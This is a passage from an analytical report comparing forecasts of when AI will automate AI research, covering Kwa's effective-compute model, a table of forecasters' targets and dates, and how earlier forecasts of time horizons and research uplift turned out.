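Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, so this rough calculation starts from the midpoint, 37.5%. To reach 99%, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold. In Kwa's model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stays constant, the share of tasks automated reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. Going from 90% to 99% takes 2.7 of those years.

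The full model's median forecast is 2032. The model accounts for slower growth in labor and computing power after 2029 and for improvements becoming harder to find. Together, these effects slightly outweigh the extra speed from automation.

Kwa deliberately made the cautious assumptions that AI never automates quite everything, that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. The model also leaves out any further speedup that AI with superhuman research taste might bring. Its treatment of labor and computing power is less cautious than the AI Futures Project's, because in Kwa's model plentiful computing power can more easily make up for scarce labor.

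The date depends most on β and v. With a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the model still gives 2034, and only a high β combined with slow automation pushes the date past 2036. Kwa calls the parameters "basically educated guesses" and thinks the model probably can't be tested against earlier years, because AI automated so little before 2025.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that the model's starting level of automation is a little low. The rough calculation puts the automated share at just under half in mid-2026, but Kwa's later estimate that AI multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 corresponds to 60% in this model. Restarting the calculation from 60% in mid-2026 brings the date of 99% automation forward by only about half a year.

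### Present forecasts and their targets

The dates in current forecasts are hard to compare because each forecaster means something different by automation. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability instead of a date.

| Forecast | Target | Date |
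|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best people without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Nearly full automation at Anthropic | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher working under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
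| Redwood Research | Fully automated AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of research tasks automated | Median of 2032 |

Todd's dates are close to those from extending Anthropic's index in a straight line. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, or about four percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach about two-thirds by mid-June 2027 and 95% by the end of 2027. But two points aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve, and an S-shaped curve through the same points would pass 50% in October 2026 and 99% around the start of June 2027.

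The index also counts work that a person still supervises. Even an index of 100% could therefore leave people involved in every task.

OpenAI's target is easier to reach than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because it allows human supervision and doesn't require the system to outperform the best people. The target is a goal rather than a forecast, though OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward it. OpenAI also says that rapid self-improvement by AI isn't necessarily worth pursuing, even if it becomes possible.

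Naam argues against all extrapolations from test horizons. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied an 80% horizon 111 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records. He also thinks that horizons on actual work are growing far more slowly than the scenario predicts, which would affect the dates much more than a lower starting point would.

In the curves fitted to OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, which amounts to one doubling in almost two years. At that rate, it wouldn't reach a working month until the mid-2040s. This date deserves little weight, because it comes from a three-minute difference between two uncertain estimates. But it shows that the rate of improvement at high reliability is a bigger source of disagreement than the current gap between tests and work.

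Forecasters also disagree about what would follow. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson accepts that full automation now looks much closer, but is still unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

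Forecasts of test results in 2026 were mostly too low. On January 14, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 for December. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Within two months of her forecast, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

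She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. That may be too high if the best horizon in November was about 40 hours, although METR's measurements are very uncertain for horizons this long.

Redwood Research made a similar error in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. It extended METR's trend to predict horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. METR measured horizons of 17.4 and 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April, more than half a year before the forecast date. Both forecasts gave too much weight to the slower growth of earlier years.

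Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's central figures for Anthropic in October imply a factor of about 1.7, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Redwood had argued that AI would greatly speed up progress only once it was much more capable. If METR's estimate is correct, large effects began earlier.

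Predictions of full automation have tended to be too early. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood took this to include AI that could do virtually all AI research without people, and gave it a 6% chance by early 2027. The outcome is still open, since Redwood would count the prediction as clearly wrong only if AI fell obviously short at the start of July 2027.

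Redwood also worked out which milestones AI should reach first if Anthropic's forecast was right. By June 2026, AI would succeed more than half the time at engineering tasks that take a company's employees two weeks, and by September at tasks that take them many months. By December, it would fully automate research engineering. OpenAI's agents were far behind this schedule in October, when they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. In late September, METR thought it unlikely that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

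Redwood's own forecast was more accurate. Redwood expected that in early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full workday. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Redwood was therefore too cautious about test results but if anything slightly optimistic about work inside a company, at least judging by OpenAI.

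A forecast about code also came true late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Anthropic's securities filing put Claude's share of the company's code above 90% in September 2026, a year after the end of that range, but his forecast was not limited to Anthropic's code.

The team behind the *AI 2027* scenario considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as good as human experts, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

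Such an average hides large differences between predictions. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the measure closest to research automation, was only 17% of the forecast, and that the overall score mostly reflected benchmarks and data center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the forecast, had since exceeded it.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A few months of better models can't fully explain the change from 17% to five months ahead. The project had relied on weak evidence about uplift earlier in the year, and its newer figure depends on METR's estimate for a single company.

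The project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new one assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The April and November 2026 updates moved the dates earlier again, as AI models improved faster than the project had expected and METR reported a larger effect on research.

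The recent agreement on earlier dates is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for their change, and Cotra and Davidson also revised their views because of it. Several of these forecasters also comment on one another's drafts. If METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check, is too high, many of the new dates are probably too early.
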